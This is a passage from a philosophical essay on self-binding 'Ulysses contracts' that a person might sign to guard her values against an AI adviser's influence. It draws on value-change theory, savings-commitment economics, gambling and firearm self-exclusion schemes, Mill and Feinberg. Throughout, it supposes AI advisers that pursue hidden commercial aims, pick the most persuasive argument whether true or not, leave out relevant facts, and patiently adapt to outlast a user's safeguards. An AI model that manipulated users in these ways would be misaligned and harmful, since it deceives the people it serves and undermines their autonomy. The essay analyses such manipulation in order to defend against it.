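Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, argues that a change of values can be legitimate or illegitimate because of how it came about, whether or not the new value is good. In one of her examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects the music has something valuable in it. He listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she has joined a cult that worships it and uses psychological techniques and drugs to change its members' tastes. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference in legitimacy must come from how they acquired it.

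Ammann proposes looking at how far a person directed a change in her own values, and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She also describes Finley, who had no particular interest in jazz until a recommendation system began showing Finley videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley was obsessed. Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she offers her account as a starting point.

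Ruth's year with the adviser could easily resemble Finley's weeks of videos. She did not set out to reconsider her giving, and the company behind the adviser has its own commercial interests. She could stop using the adviser any day, but the experiment with hidden aims suggests she might not notice any reason to.

Judging the process can also count against the contract. A Ulysses contract makes it harder for a person to change course, and that difficulty was one reason Elsa's experience was objectionable. Ammann argues that preventing legitimate changes can itself be a moral harm. If Ruth kept giving only because her contract made it hard to think about stopping, her loyalty would be no more self-directed than Finley's obsession.

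The process test is least helpful when a manipulative adviser happens to be right. In the third row of the table, the adviser earns a commission from a care agency. It considers a dozen arguments and sends the one most likely to make Ruth hire a carer for her mother. If a false argument had been more persuasive, it would have sent that instead. But the argument it sends is sound: her mother needs help at home, nobody else can pay for it, and Ruth owes her mother more than she owes strangers.

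If Ruth rejected this argument because of where it came from, her mother would go without care. She should separate how she came to hear the argument from the reasons that support it. She can check the facts, such as what a carer costs, without trusting the adviser. She can also ask someone with no stake in the decision to go through the argument with her, including the best objections to it. If it would have convinced her in that conversation, the adviser's motives are a good reason to change advisers, but not to disregard her mother's need for care.

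This remedy is only partial. Ruth can confirm the price of a carer, but neither she nor Peter has a similar way to confirm that a mother's needs outweigh those of strangers. As Dai argued, nobody can reliably tell drift from progress on moral questions. Even if everything the adviser told Ruth was true, it could also mislead her by what it left out, such as a local charity's offer of free visits. So she would need to look for missing arguments as well as check the ones she heard.

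A good process can also lead to a bad value. In the last row of the table, the adviser is honest and Ruth thinks carefully, but both miss the same mistake. The process test would let her act on the argument, which seems right, because people have no better way to change their minds than careful reasoning. But passing the test shows only that she is entitled to her new view, which may still be wrong.

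### A standard both selves could accept

Ruth may also change her mind about which processes count as good. Her earlier self might endorse only changes that came from arguments, while her later self also trusts what she learned by caring for her mother. A fair test would therefore use a standard that both selves could accept.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher, wanted such a standard when he was deciding whether to adopt a child. He expected his values to be different if he became a parent. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person in this position should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. He should then choose by a weighted average of the values of his past, present and future selves. If $u_E$ and $u_L$ are the values that Ruth's earlier and later selves give to stopping her donations, and $w$ is the weight of the later self, the combined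 value is

$$U=(1-w)\,u_E+w\,u_L$$

Suppose that both selves count continuing to give as 0, and that the earlier self counts stopping as a loss of 10 while the later self counts it as a gain of 6. Stopping is then better only if the later self has more than 62.5% of the weight. If every year counted equally, the earlier self would be weighted by the 12 years in which Ruth has given, and the later self by the perhaps 35 years with her new values. The later self would have 74% of the weight, so Ruth should stop.

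Equal weights for every year would also reward successful manipulation. If a manipulator changed someone's values early and permanently, most of that person's years would count in favor of the new values. If the adviser made Ruth feel more strongly, so that she counted stopping as a gain of 20, her later self would need only a third of the weight to win. The obvious correction is to give less weight to values she acquired through manipulation, but identifying them requires the process test again.

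Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to how a person should set the weights. Even with the right weights, the method requires measuring both selves' values on a common scale. Schelling doubts that such a scale exists, for the same reason that many economists doubt anyone can measure whether one person enjoys a meal more than another. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) says philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. A person could make the choice with the highest weighted average and still wonder whether it was her own.

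The two selves may find it easier to agree on a procedure than on a formula. Ruth could ask what rules she would want if she didn't know whether she was the self who wrote the contract or the one who wanted to leave it. She would have to consider the risks of being manipulated and of being trapped. She would probably accept a short delay, because it burdens the later self little and gives the earlier self some protection, but she would be unlikely to give either self a permanent veto.

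She could use the delay to check whether the change meets criteria that both selves accept. She should be able to explain what changed her mind, and her reasons should still convince her after she hears the objections from someone with nothing to gain. She should also be willing to accept the same process if it had made a selfish person generous. An aspirant may struggle to explain her change of mind, because some of what she has learned may be hard to put into words. She can instead point to the months of deliberate effort she spent learning it.

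Kanwal and Tran's account suggests why the two selves might agree on criteria like these. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants and practical goals to long-term commitments and abstract values. Ruth's two selves may disagree about a tenth of her salary and still both care about honesty and want not to be fooled. Agreeing on criteria would be harder if the adviser had also changed those deeper values. If Ruth had come to believe that arguments don't matter and that she should trust her feelings, she might see no point in listening to Peter's objections. Even if both selves want to follow sound arguments, they may disagree about which arguments are sound.

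### Does the contract still bind her?

In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) offers a principle that explains many of these cases. He argues that a person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only to the extent that her earlier decision expresses her enduring values better than her later decision does. A contract can therefore bind someone who still has her old values but is failing to act on them.

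If Ruth is tired one evening and breaks her rule about discussing donations with the adviser, she still believes in the rule, so it binds her. But the nobleman no longer has his socialist values, so the young man's instructions no longer bind him. On Franklin-Hall's principle, Ruth's contract would have the least authority in the situation she fears most, where she has lost her commitment and doesn't miss it.

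Much depends on which values count as hers. If the adviser used repetition to cover up a commitment that would return after a few weeks' break, she arguably still has that commitment, and the contract still expresses her values. If the commitment does not return, the contract is much harder to defend, even if the adviser wronged her by manipulating her, because she no longer holds the values it expresses. Someone could reply that values produced by manipulation never really become a person's own. That is most plausible for someone like Elsa in the weeks after the cult, and much less so for a person who has lived by her new values for twenty years and built a family around them.

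### What the enforcer may do

Even if Ruth would be wrong to break her contract, Amira may have no right to stop her. People are often wrong to break promises that nobody has the right to force them to keep. Conversely, Amira may be justified in holding Ruth to the contract for a while even if Ruth turns out to be right, because Amira can't know that yet.

A case from the *Hastings Center Report* shows how little an enforcer can rely on what the person says afterwards. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) describes J.S., a psychiatric patient who agreed to take an experimental medication in a research programme but later refused it. The research unit's lawyers decided that his earlier consent did not override this refusal, so the unit withdrew him. When he was back on his antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance. His reaction suggests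 that the decision deprived him of something he valued, but the staff had to decide before they knew how he would react, while he was refusing an unproven drug.

The law mostly allows the later self to override the earlier one. Schelling notes that an American could not legally authorise the managers of a weight-loss camp to hold him when he asked to go. In England and Wales, an advance refusal of treatment does not apply while the patient has the capacity to decide for herself. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) observes that contract law otherwise gives little weight to regret, and argues against favouring the self who wants to get out. But the other party to an ordinary contract has their own interest in it, as a lender does in being repaid. Amira would lose nothing if Ruth broke her rule about Saturdays.

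Some philosophers think an enforcer may sometimes hold even a competent person. *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003) argues that this need not be strong paternalism, which means overruling a competent person for her own good, because a Ulysses contract is a plan she made for her own future. A related defence is that respecting someone's autonomy means helping her shape her life over time, as well as giving her what she wants now. This makes sense for a patient with bipolar disorder, who after recovering will have to live with the debts from a manic week. It works less well for Ruth, because the person living with the results may no longer want what the plan was for. Standing and Lawlor's appeal to degrees of competence doesn't help in her case either.

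Amira's position is easier to defend if she doesn't have to use force. Ulysses's crew had to tie him down, but the nobleman's wife only has to withhold her consent, and Amira only has to pass on money that Ruth has already given her. The amount at stake also matters. The wife's refusal permanently deprives her husband of his estates, even though she uses no force, while Amira's refusal costs Ruth sixty days' donations, or about 1.6% of a year's salary.

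A rough calculation shows why so short a hold needs little evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that Ruth's change of mind is value drift. Suppose that if it is, and Amira releases her immediately, Ruth will give nothing for five years, which amounts to half a year's salary. Suppose also that a sixty-day pause would restore her commitment in half of such cases. If a pound wrongly kept is as bad as a pound wrongly given away, the pause is worthwhile when

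$$p\times 0.5\times 50 > (1-p)\times 1.6$$

This holds when $p$ is above about 6%. If Amira could instead hold Ruth to her donations for the full five years, a mistake would cost Ruth half a year's salary, and $p$ would have to be above 50%. Even then, Amira would be overruling a competent adult for years based on a guess about how her mind had changed. The 6% threshold would rise if pauses rarely worked or if Ruth urgently needed the money.

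During the sixty days, Amira may learn something that suggests manipulation, such as the adviser's commission from the care agency. She should tell Ruth, who can then reconsider the argument. If Ruth checks the argument, hears Peter's objections and still wants to pay for her mother's care, Amira should let her stop giving, even if she thinks Ruth is making a mistake. Amira can keep arguing with her, as any friend might.

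The nobleman's wife is in a harder position, because her promise has no time limit and the peasants will lose the land if she gives in. She may believe that they have a better claim to it than her husband. That could be a good reason to refuse him, but it would be her own reason. If she refuses on that ground, she should tell him that she disagrees, not that she is only doing what he wants.

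## How should such a commitment be revised or ended?

A commitment like Ruth's should end on a date fixed in advance. Before then, she should be able to leave after a delay long enough for a passing influence to wear off. Being able to leave lets her correct any mistake she made in November, and the delay keeps the contract binding when she first wants to cancel it. Economists have studied this trade-off between flexibility and commitment in savings, and several public schemes for gamblers and people at risk of suicide have exit rules that address it.

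### Commitment and flexibility

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analyse a person deciding how much freedom to leave herself over her future spending. When the time comes to spend, she will know things she doesn't know today, such as whether the boiler has broken, and she wants to be able to act on them. But she also expects to overspend whatever her needs are, and nobody else can check how great those needs are. If other people could check, she could write a contract that allowed the right amount for each need.

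She has $y$ to divide between spending $c$ now and savings $k$ for later. Her need for money now is $\theta$, which averages 1 and has a known upper limit. Before she learns $\theta$, she wants to maximise the average of

$$\theta U(c)+W(k)$$

When the time comes, she will instead maximise

$$\theta U(c)+\beta W(k)$$

where $\beta$ is less than 1 if she is tempted. Her earlier and later selves agree about how much a given need matters and disagree only about the weight of the future. The earlier self can't reward or punish the later one. She can only remove some of the combinations of $c$ and $k$ that the later self would otherwise have.

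Amador and colleagues prove that the best set of options always includes a minimum level of savings. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.8 and the greatest possible need is 1.5. A tempted person with a need of 1 behaves just like an untempted person with a need of 1.25, so a rule that stopped one would stop the other too. But someone who behaves as if her need were 1.6 must be overspending, because no real need is that great, and refusing her costs nothing. The minimum should in fact start to bind somewhat before that point. The threshold $\theta_p$, if it lies inside the range of possible needs, satisfies

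$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta}=\mathrm{E}[\theta\mid\theta\geq\theta_p]$$

At the threshold, the need a person appears to have equals the average real need of everyone at or above it.

For example, suppose she has £900, her need is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and $U$ and $W$ are both logarithms. With $\beta$ at 0.8, the threshold is 1 and she should require herself to save at least £400. If her need is 1.5, she would save only £313 without the rule, but the rule makes her save £40 more than the £360 her earlier self would have wanted. So even the best rule sometimes prevents her from meeting a real need, and she accepts this because it prevents more overspending in other cases. The minimum rises as temptation gets stronger, to about £434 if $\beta$ is 0.6 and to £450 if $\beta$ is 0.5, at which point she saves the same amount whatever her need.

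A minimum with complete freedom above it is the best possible rule only under a further condition. If $F$ is the probability distribution of needs and $f$ its density, then

$$F(\theta)+(1-\beta)\,\theta f(\theta)$$

must not decrease anywhere below the threshold. In practice, this limits how steeply the density can fall as needs grow. With $\beta$ at 0.8, it may fall by up to about 6% for each 1% rise in need. Many common distributions meet the condition, especially when temptation is mild. Where it fails, the person can do better by also removing some middling options, since most people who would have chosen them then spend less. In some cases, it even helps to make an option wasteful so that only people who really need it will take it.

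### How far the savings model applies to values

Amador and colleagues point out that their results depend on a disagreement, whatever its source. They apply the same mathematics to a parent who wants a child to study more than the child wants to, and to citizens who want a government to spend less. Ruth could likewise treat her adviser's influence as a bias in her later choices. Her equivalent of minimum savings would be a minimum donation. She might let herself cut her donations from 10% of her salary to 6% without explaining why, but no further.

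The model assumes that Ruth knows how strong the bias is, or at least how likely each strength is, and that the bias always pushes the same way. She knows neither. The model also assumes that both selves agree on what counts as a real need, but an adviser could change her view of that too. If the adviser persuaded Ruth that she deserved a more comfortable life, she would sincerely report a great need for the money, and her report would be correct by her new values.

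Without an upper limit on needs, the threshold may not exist, and Amador and colleagues show that complete flexibility can then be best. Ruth can't put a limit on how good a reason for stopping might turn out to be, so a floor with no exceptions would be hard to defend.

A change of values also tends to last. The model's extension to many periods assumes that each period's need is independent of the one before, whereas Halac and Yared study shocks that persist. If Ruth's values had changed for good, a floor would have to hold for as long as she disagreed with it. That would amount to permanent control over a competent person, which Amira has no right to exercise.

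An exit clause should release Ruth as soon as she shows evidence of a reason that other people can verify, such as a lost job. If they can't verify her reason, the clause should hold her to the commitment for a fixed time, however strongly she feels. That time should be short, because the clause will sometimes hold her when she has good reason to leave.

### Leaving a gambling scheme

All companies licensed to offer online gambling in Great Britain must take part in Gamstop, a free scheme that lets people block themselves from all of them at once. Under terms that Gamstop (2026) updated in May, people choose a minimum period of six months, one year or five years and can't end the block during that period. After that, the block continues until they contact Gamstop, complete a removal process and wait at least 24 hours. If they never make contact, it lasts up to another seven years.

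Since December 2024, people have also been able to choose five-year periods that renew automatically. Gamstop's *Can I self exclude for more than five years* explains that they can turn renewal off only in the last six months of a period. The scheme's chief executive told SBC News (2026) that more people were choosing automatic renewal.

In July, Gamstop (2026) reported that 614,738 people were on the register, more than half of them for five years and only a quarter for six months. So many people will accept a long restriction with no early exit, although few smokers or savers in the trials signed up for any commitment. The figures don't show how much less these people gamble, and the block can't stop anyone from using an unlicensed site.

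Registrations for gambling self-exclusion typically fell while England were playing in the summer's World Cup and often rose on the next working day. Gamblers can apparently bind themselves when they look back on a bad evening with regret. Someone whose values had drifted would not feel that regret, so she would have to bind herself before the drift began.

British deposit limits, which cap how much a customer can pay into a gambling account, are much easier to leave. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* contains the wording set to apply from 30 September 2026. A company must lower a limit immediately when a customer asks. It may raise one only after at least 24 hours, and only if the customer then confirms that she still wants the change. The Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* had already introduced this rule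 from 31 October 2025.

It makes sense to tighten a commitment quickly and loosen it slowly when tightening is safe, as with gambling, where a person who bets less than she meant to gives up little. Ruth can't assume that restricting her sources of information is safe. If her adviser convinced her that Peter was a bad influence, she might stop reading what he chose for her, which would leave her more dependent on the adviser. She could let new limits on her use of AI start immediately but make herself wait before cutting off a person or another independent source.

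### Leaving a do-not-sell list

Some U.S. states let people add themselves to a list that prevents them from buying a gun. The Trace (2024) describes the aim as letting people who are worried about their mental health ban themselves until they feel better. Colorado became the fifth state to pass such a law, after Washington, Utah, Virginia and Delaware. KUNC's *Colorado's do not sell firearms registry on pace to go live* (2026) reported in February that the state's registry should open by the end of the year.

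The states have different rules for ending the ban. The Code of Virginia's *Voluntary enrollment and removal* (2020) makes people wait 21 days after asking to leave. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Voluntary Do-Not-Sell Act* (2025), the ban lasts for 30 days after the state accepts a person's request to end it. Within 24 hours of receiving the request, the state tells any contacts she has named, who can check on her but can't veto her decision. The Utah Department of Public Safety's *Voluntary Temporary Firearms Restriction* (2023) offers one list that lasts 180 days and another with no end date. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 9.41.350* lets people file to leave no sooner than seven days after they join.

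| Scheme | When a person can ask to leave | Wait after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Gamstop | After six months, one year or five years | At least 24 hours |
| British deposit limits | At any time | At least 24 hours, then a second confirmation |
| British banks' gambling blocks | At any time | Usually 48 or 72 hours |
| Virginia's list | At any time | 21 days |
| Colorado's list | At any time | 30 days |
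| Utah's 180-day list | After 30 days | Three business days |
| Utah's indefinite list | After 90 days | Three business days |

Very few people seem to have joined the early lists. Bearing Arms (2022), a gun-rights website, relayed newspaper reports that 13 people had signed up in Washington by July 2020 and five in Utah by July 2022. These counts are old, come from the first months of each programme, and are far too small to show whether the lists save lives. *Suicide prevention and mood disorders* argues for voluntary lists partly from studies of guns removed by court order in Connecticut and Indiana, which suggested that about one life was saved for every ten removals. People who choose to join a list may be at lower or higher risk than those whose guns were removed involuntarily.

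The waiting periods have a clear rationale. Colorado's legislators cite a study in which most survivors of firearm suicide attempts had been having suicidal thoughts for less than a day. A 30-day wait would far outlast such a crisis. Political persuasion lasts much longer. In the *Science* experiments, more than a third of its effect remained after a month. A contract against AI influence therefore needs a wait of months, while a day or two may be enough for an urge to gamble.

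### When is it reasonable to reopen a resolution?

An exit rule sets how long Ruth must wait after asking to leave, but she also has to decide when to ask. If she reconsidered her giving every evening, the adviser's remarks would have many more chances to influence her.

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. On his account, weakness of will means abandoning resolutions too readily. Temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires, so a person who asks herself while tempted what would be best may get the wrong answer. Holton thinks it is reasonable to have a habit of not reconsidering a resolution when faced with the inclinations it was meant to overcome. It is reasonable to reconsider when circumstances have changed so much that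 the resolution no longer serves its purpose, or when keeping it would bring serious suffering she hadn't foreseen. She can also remind herself of her reasons for the resolution without reconsidering it.

This gives Ruth fairly clear guidance in easy cases. If she feels one evening that she deserves a better holiday, she should leave the question closed, because she made the contract with such feelings in mind. If her mother breaks a hip, she should reopen it. A new moral argument falls in between. Her circumstances haven't changed, but the argument may show that the resolution was a mistake from the start. But a persuader could also present the old inclination as a new discovery, for example by telling her that research on burnout shows she needs to spend more on herself.

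The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that plans are useful because they are fairly stable, since people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate their actions over time and with other people. He therefore judges habits of reconsidering plans by how well they serve a person in the long run. On this view, Ruth can reasonably decide to reconsider her giving only on set dates or when something important happens, even though she will sometimes respond late to a good argument.

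In later work on temptation, Bratman added a test based on regret. When a person's preferences shift temporarily, she should ask whether she would be glad at the end of the plan to have kept to it, and sorry if she hadn't. Someone who declines a third drink will usually be glad the next morning. The test can't determine whether Ruth's contract should survive a lasting change in her values, because she would judge it by whichever values she ended up with. It is more useful for deciding how long the contract should bind her. If she still expects to regret keeping it after a temporary shift would have faded, that regret is no longer a sign of mere temptation.

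### What an exit clause can contain

An exit clause can release Ruth too easily when her values have drifted, or hold her too long when she has a good reason to leave. Most devices reduce one of these errors but do little about the other or make it worse. It also matters how well they work against a patient persuader, meaning an adviser that can wait for months and adapt to whatever it knows about the contract.

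An expiry date keeps a single decision in November from governing Ruth's life long after anyone remembers why she made it. But the persuader could wait until the contract expired, or spend the year making renewal seem unnecessary. Gamstop guards against this by continuing the block until the person asks to end it. That seems right for gamblers, most of whom probably still want not to gamble. But Ruth's contract should lapse if she does nothing, because by then nobody can assume that she still accepts it.

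A delay protects her from leaving on an impulse, or under an influence that would soon have faded. But the persuader can try repeatedly. Suppose that each attempt makes her ask to leave, and has only a 10% chance of an effect that lasts through the sixty days. After six attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

$$1-0.9^6\approx 0.47$$

She can reduce this risk by not repeating the same request for a few months, while still allowing herself to ask at any time if she has a new reason. Two more months of payments might give Ruth time to think, but they might also strengthen her attachment to giving. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people persist more with a failing course of action once they have invested in it. A longer delay would therefore not necessarily be more neutral.

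Requiring a second person's consent reduces impulsive exits further, because a friend may see that Ruth is exhausted or repeating someone else's phrases. It also lets the friend wrongly keep her in the contract. A persuader could influence the friend through the friend's own AI adviser, or gradually convince Ruth that the friend is controlling. Colorado's rule avoids giving anyone that power, since the contacts are only notified. Ruth could instead need Amira's consent only to leave earlier than the contract allows. Amira could then spare her an unnecessary wait but couldn't stop her from leaving once the wait was over.

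If Ruth reviews her decision during a period away from AI, nobody can repeat the adviser's suggestions to her while she thinks. This mainly keeps her from ending the commitment just because she has heard the same suggestions many times. It can also help her end it for a good reason, since a view that survives the break deserves more confidence. She should choose the review dates in advance, because Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that scarcity makes people put more weight on immediate relief, and a review just after an expensive month could lead her to decide against giving for that reason alone. The persuader's best response would be to change her habits before the break. By then she might have new friends or a larger mortgage, which would go on influencing her without any AI.

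Hearing a different source argue against what she now wants to do can correct either error. If she wants to stop giving, she should talk to someone who still gives, and if she wants to renew the contract, she should talk to Peter. A persuader could prepare her to resist the other side's arguments by showing her weak versions of them in advance. People who have already rejected a weak form of an argument are more likely to resist a strong one, an effect psychologists call inoculation. The other source can reduce this effect by asking her to state the opposing case first and then correcting her version.

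Small trial exposures reduce the risk of holding her too long. Instead of ending the ban on discussing donations, Ruth could have one conversation about them, compare her views before and after, and wait a week before deciding whether to allow another. If an adviser repeated an obviously false claim about her charity, she would find out at little cost. But a persuader could give balanced answers during the trial and return to persuasion afterwards. Small pushes would also escape notice. If her own rating of how much giving matters varied by about 5 points from day to day, she would need roughly

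$$\left(\frac{2\times 5}{0.3}\right)^2\approx 1{,}100$$

conversations to detect an average push of 0.3 points with reasonable confidence. A successful trial is therefore a reason to allow another limited one, and not to drop the restriction altogether.

These devices work better together because a persuader would need different methods to defeat them. An influence that outlasted the delay might still fade after an hour with someone who gives. But a persuader who could permanently change Ruth's values, along with those of her friends, would defeat every device here that lets her leave. Only a contract she could never leave would stop such a persuader, but it would also keep her from leaving when she heard a good argument for doing so.

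### Ruth's exit clause

Ruth could add the following clause to her contract.

6. I can loosen or end this contract as follows.
   - It ends on 31 October next year unless I renew it. Before renewing, I will spend two weeks without using AI for personal matters and hear Peter's case against renewal. No renewal can last more than a year.
   - If I lose my job, or can't pay for something my family urgently needs, I will show Amira the evidence. I can then reduce or stop my donations immediately.
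   - For any other reason, I can ask in writing to change or end any part of the contract. The change takes effect after sixty days if I confirm it then. I will not use AI for personal matters in the meantime, and I will hear the best case against the change from someone who disagrees with it.
   - Amira can shorten the wait but can't extend it. She does not have to agree with my reasons.
   - If I don't confirm a request, the contract continues. I can ask again at any time for a new reason, but I will wait three months before giving the same one.
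   - New limits on my use of AI can start immediately. New limits on hearing from people or reading independent sources must go through the sixty-day wait.

She should not show this clause to her adviser, which would then know how long its influence had to last.

Suppose Ruth's mother breaks a hip in March and needs help at home. A carer would cost £300 a month, and Ruth donates £400. She could pay for the carer by giving up family holidays, so this isn't the kind of emergency that lets her stop donating immediately. She has simply come to think that her mother has a stronger claim on the money than strangers do. Nobody can verify that change of mind, although Amira can see the hospital letter and the carer's prices.

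Ruth writes down her reasons and talks to a colleague who also gives a tenth of her salary. The colleague doesn't change Ruth's mind about her mother, but points out that Ruth needs only £300 of the £400, so Ruth changes her request and will keep giving £100 a month. The contract has improved a good decision. Since the carer has to start soon, Amira agrees to end the wait after two weeks, which keeps the delay short.

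Suppose instead that nothing has happened to her mother. In June, after several months of Saturday conversations, Ruth asks to stop giving. She writes that she has done her share and that nobody else at work gives anything. In her November statement, she had written that other people giving nothing shouldn't change her mind, and she can't say what she has learned since then, so Amira has no reason to shorten the wait. Ruth goes without AI for personal matters, keeps paying, and meets the colleague, who asks her why her share should depend on what other people do.

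If repetition produced Ruth's wish to stop, the wish may well have faded by August. If it has, she doesn't confirm her request, and the donations continue. If she still wants to stop on the sixtieth day, she can confirm the request and leave, even though her colleague and Amira both think her reason is bad.

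## Does choosing it oneself answer the objections to imposed insulation?

If a person chooses insulation freely and can change her mind, her choice answers the objection that she didn't consent, and most of the objection about paternalism. It reduces but doesn't remove the worry that whoever sets the filter has too much power. It does little to help her discover that she was wrong, and it can't justify restricting people who never chose insulation, such as children in a community that has cut itself off.

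### Ruth's rule as a law

Suppose a government worried about AI influence required every AI adviser to say nothing about how much people should give away. This rule would be almost the same as the first clause of Ruth's contract, but she could object to it on four grounds. She never consented to it. The government would be treating her as unable to cope with an ordinary conversation. Officials would decide which remarks the rule covered, and might later extend it to other subjects. And if she was wrong about giving, she would be less likely to find out.

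If a person writes the rule herself, the complaint about consent no longer applies. The rule also restricts only those who ask for it, so it doesn't burden people who don't need it. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), opposed limiting the number of beer houses because this inconvenienced everyone on account of the few who would drink too much, and because it treated working people like children.

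Consent removes most of the paternalism too. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought the criminal law should never forbid a sufficiently voluntary choice just because it might harm the person making it, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. When Ruth asks Amira to hold her money, Amira isn't overruling anyone. If Ruth asks for the money back in June and Amira refuses, the problem returns, but for sixty days at most.

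Some imposed rules are less paternalistic because they restrict the persuader instead of the listener. Mill thought people should generally be free to recommend anything that others are free to do, but he hesitated when the adviser profits from the advice, as the owner of a gambling house does. He left open whether the law should punish the owner but not the gambler. But he thought the state was justified in restricting alcohol sellers and demanding guarantees from them, because they had an interest in encouraging drunkenness. Similarly, a law could forbid AI advisers from taking secret commissions. It would protect Ruth without limiting what she may hear, so it wouldn't need her consent.

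Consent weakens the objection to the filter-setter's power but doesn't remove it. Mill feared that a general system of state education would mould everyone alike and create a "despotism over the mind". If people choose their own filters, they may choose different ones, and they can switch if they are dissatisfied. But Ruth would choose only the subject, while the company that made her filter would decide which remarks touched on it. If most people bought filters from the same three companies, those companies would greatly influence what a whole population heard, even though every customer had chosen freely.

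Consent does least to answer the objection that insulation blocks moral correction. A slaveholder in 1830 might gladly have used a filter that removed every argument for abolition. Choosing the filter himself would not have made him more likely to discover that slavery was wrong, and the people he enslaved would not have agreed to it. Ruth's contract leaves room for correction because of its exceptions, and a law with the same exceptions would leave just as much.

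### Is the consent good enough?

A person who refuses information in advance can't know exactly what she is refusing, but this doesn't always invalidate her consent. Someone who asks a friend not to reveal the end of a film knows what kind of thing she is missing. Ruth is in a similar position with the usual objections to giving, which she has considered for twelve years. She is in a worse position to refuse an argument that nobody has made yet, or to refuse to learn what it would be like to hold different values. Someone who grew up without hearing of evolution is in an even worse position to refuse to hear about it, because she couldn't say what the filter keeps from her or why anyone believes it.

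Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, holds that giving up all one's rights permanently requires more clearly voluntary consent than almost any other agreement. Consent to insulation can be judged on the same scale. Ruth's signature seems sufficient for a one-year contract that she can leave after sixty days, but it would not be sufficient for a filter that lasted for life.

Her community might also press her to agree. Mill disliked Mormon polygamy but tolerated it because he thought the women entered it as voluntarily as other women entered marriage. Arneson, whom Feinberg quotes, suspects that Mill still had doubts about how voluntary any woman's choice could be when the only alternative to her society's one form of marriage was spinsterhood. Today a member of a strict church might install a filter because her job, friendships and children's schooling all depend on the congregation. But pressure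 doesn't always undermine consent. She may want her friends to make it hard for her to lapse, as Ruth wants Amira to. It helps to ask what she would have lost by declining the arrangement at the start, which in Ruth's case is nothing.

Someone might also bind herself mainly because an AI adviser recommended the contract. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, points out that a persuasive AI could succeed without convincing people permanently, as long as they trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off. A contract that shut out rival advisers would serve such an AI well, and the person who signed it would think she was protecting herself.

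Ruth largely avoids this problem by writing her contract before she starts using the adviser. Someone who already uses an adviser could discuss the idea with people who don't, wait a few weeks, and refuse any contract that the company behind the recommendation would enforce. Mill approved of formalities such as signatures and witnesses because they make it harder to pass off an invalid contract as a real one. A contract for insulation could likewise record who suggested it, whether an AI helped write it, and what the person stood to lose by refusing.

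### Selling oneself into slavery

Even good consent may have limits. Mill argued that the law should not recognise a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He thought society should usually leave people's choices alone because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. But a slave can't leave, so his staying isn't evidence that he finds slavery bearable. The slave has also used his liberty to give it up, and Mill denied that the principle of freedom could require anyone to be "free not to be free".

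Mill saw that this reasoning applied well beyond slavery. Everyday life requires people to accept some limits on their freedom, and he thought they should generally keep their agreements. But he doubted that any agreement, except about money or things worth money, should be impossible to back out of. He also reported the view of Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian philosopher, that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time.

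Feinberg thinks Mill gave the wrong reason. If the law should stop people from reducing their future freedom, it should also ban cigarettes and fried food, since dying early reduces freedom too. Feinberg imagines a benevolent man who agrees to become a slave if the buyer first gives ten million dollars to medical research. That may be foolish, but Feinberg finds it no stranger than risking one's life climbing mountains. A person who is not allowed to give up his freedom is not fully in charge of his own life.

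Feinberg would still let the state refuse to enforce such contracts, for other reasons. Enforcing them would require officials to hunt down escaped slaves and prosecute anyone who helped them. Because no test could reliably show that a person had truly consented, the state might also treat every slavery contract as involuntary. This would wrongly turn away a few willing slaves to avoid enslaving anyone by mistake.

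Feinberg treats ordinary self-binding differently, giving the earlier self more authority than Franklin-Hall does. If one of two conflicting choices is clearly less voluntary, such as a sleepy man's plea to stay in bed, Feinberg would follow the other. If both are fully voluntary and the person deliberately gave up the right to change her mind, he would follow the earlier one. He regards the two selves as one person at different times, and thinks promises would make little sense otherwise. On his view, the Russian nobleman's wife still has a duty to refuse her husband, because his change of heart is what he asked her to guard against. She might be right to relent out of pity if refusing would make him permanently miserable, but she would still be breaking a real obligation.

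Feinberg is right that a person who could never bind herself would have less control over her life. But his reasons for not enforcing slavery contracts also count against permanent insulation. Nobody could reliably test whether someone had freely chosen to shut out a subject for life, and the filter would remove much of what might lead her to regret it. Mill's argument applies even if she is technically free to leave. She may stay because she has never heard of anything better, so her staying is weak evidence that the arrangement suits her.

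The limits may be looser for money. Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that people can always withdraw consent to the use of their bodies, because this consent exists partly to protect bodily integrity, but that different norms may apply to property. Ruth could therefore give Amira sixty days' donations with no right to reclaim them, just as she could have given them to the charity. A restriction on what Ruth may learn seems closer to a restriction on her body than to a gift of money, so she should always keep some way to hear what she has shut out.

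### Effects on other people

A person also can't sign away what she owes to others. In one of Feinberg's examples, a slaveholder orders his voluntary slave to kill an innocent man. The slave can't plead that he had given up his will, because the victim's right not to be killed was never the slave's to give away. Similarly, if Ruth's filter hid a message about her mother's care because it mentioned money, Ruth would share the blame for missing it, since she had consented to the filter but her mother had not.

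Private choices to stop listening can also affect people through politics. Suppose that a share $s$ of voters filter out every argument for a reform and always vote against it. To win a majority, its supporters then need this share of everyone else:

$$\frac{0.5}{1-s}$$

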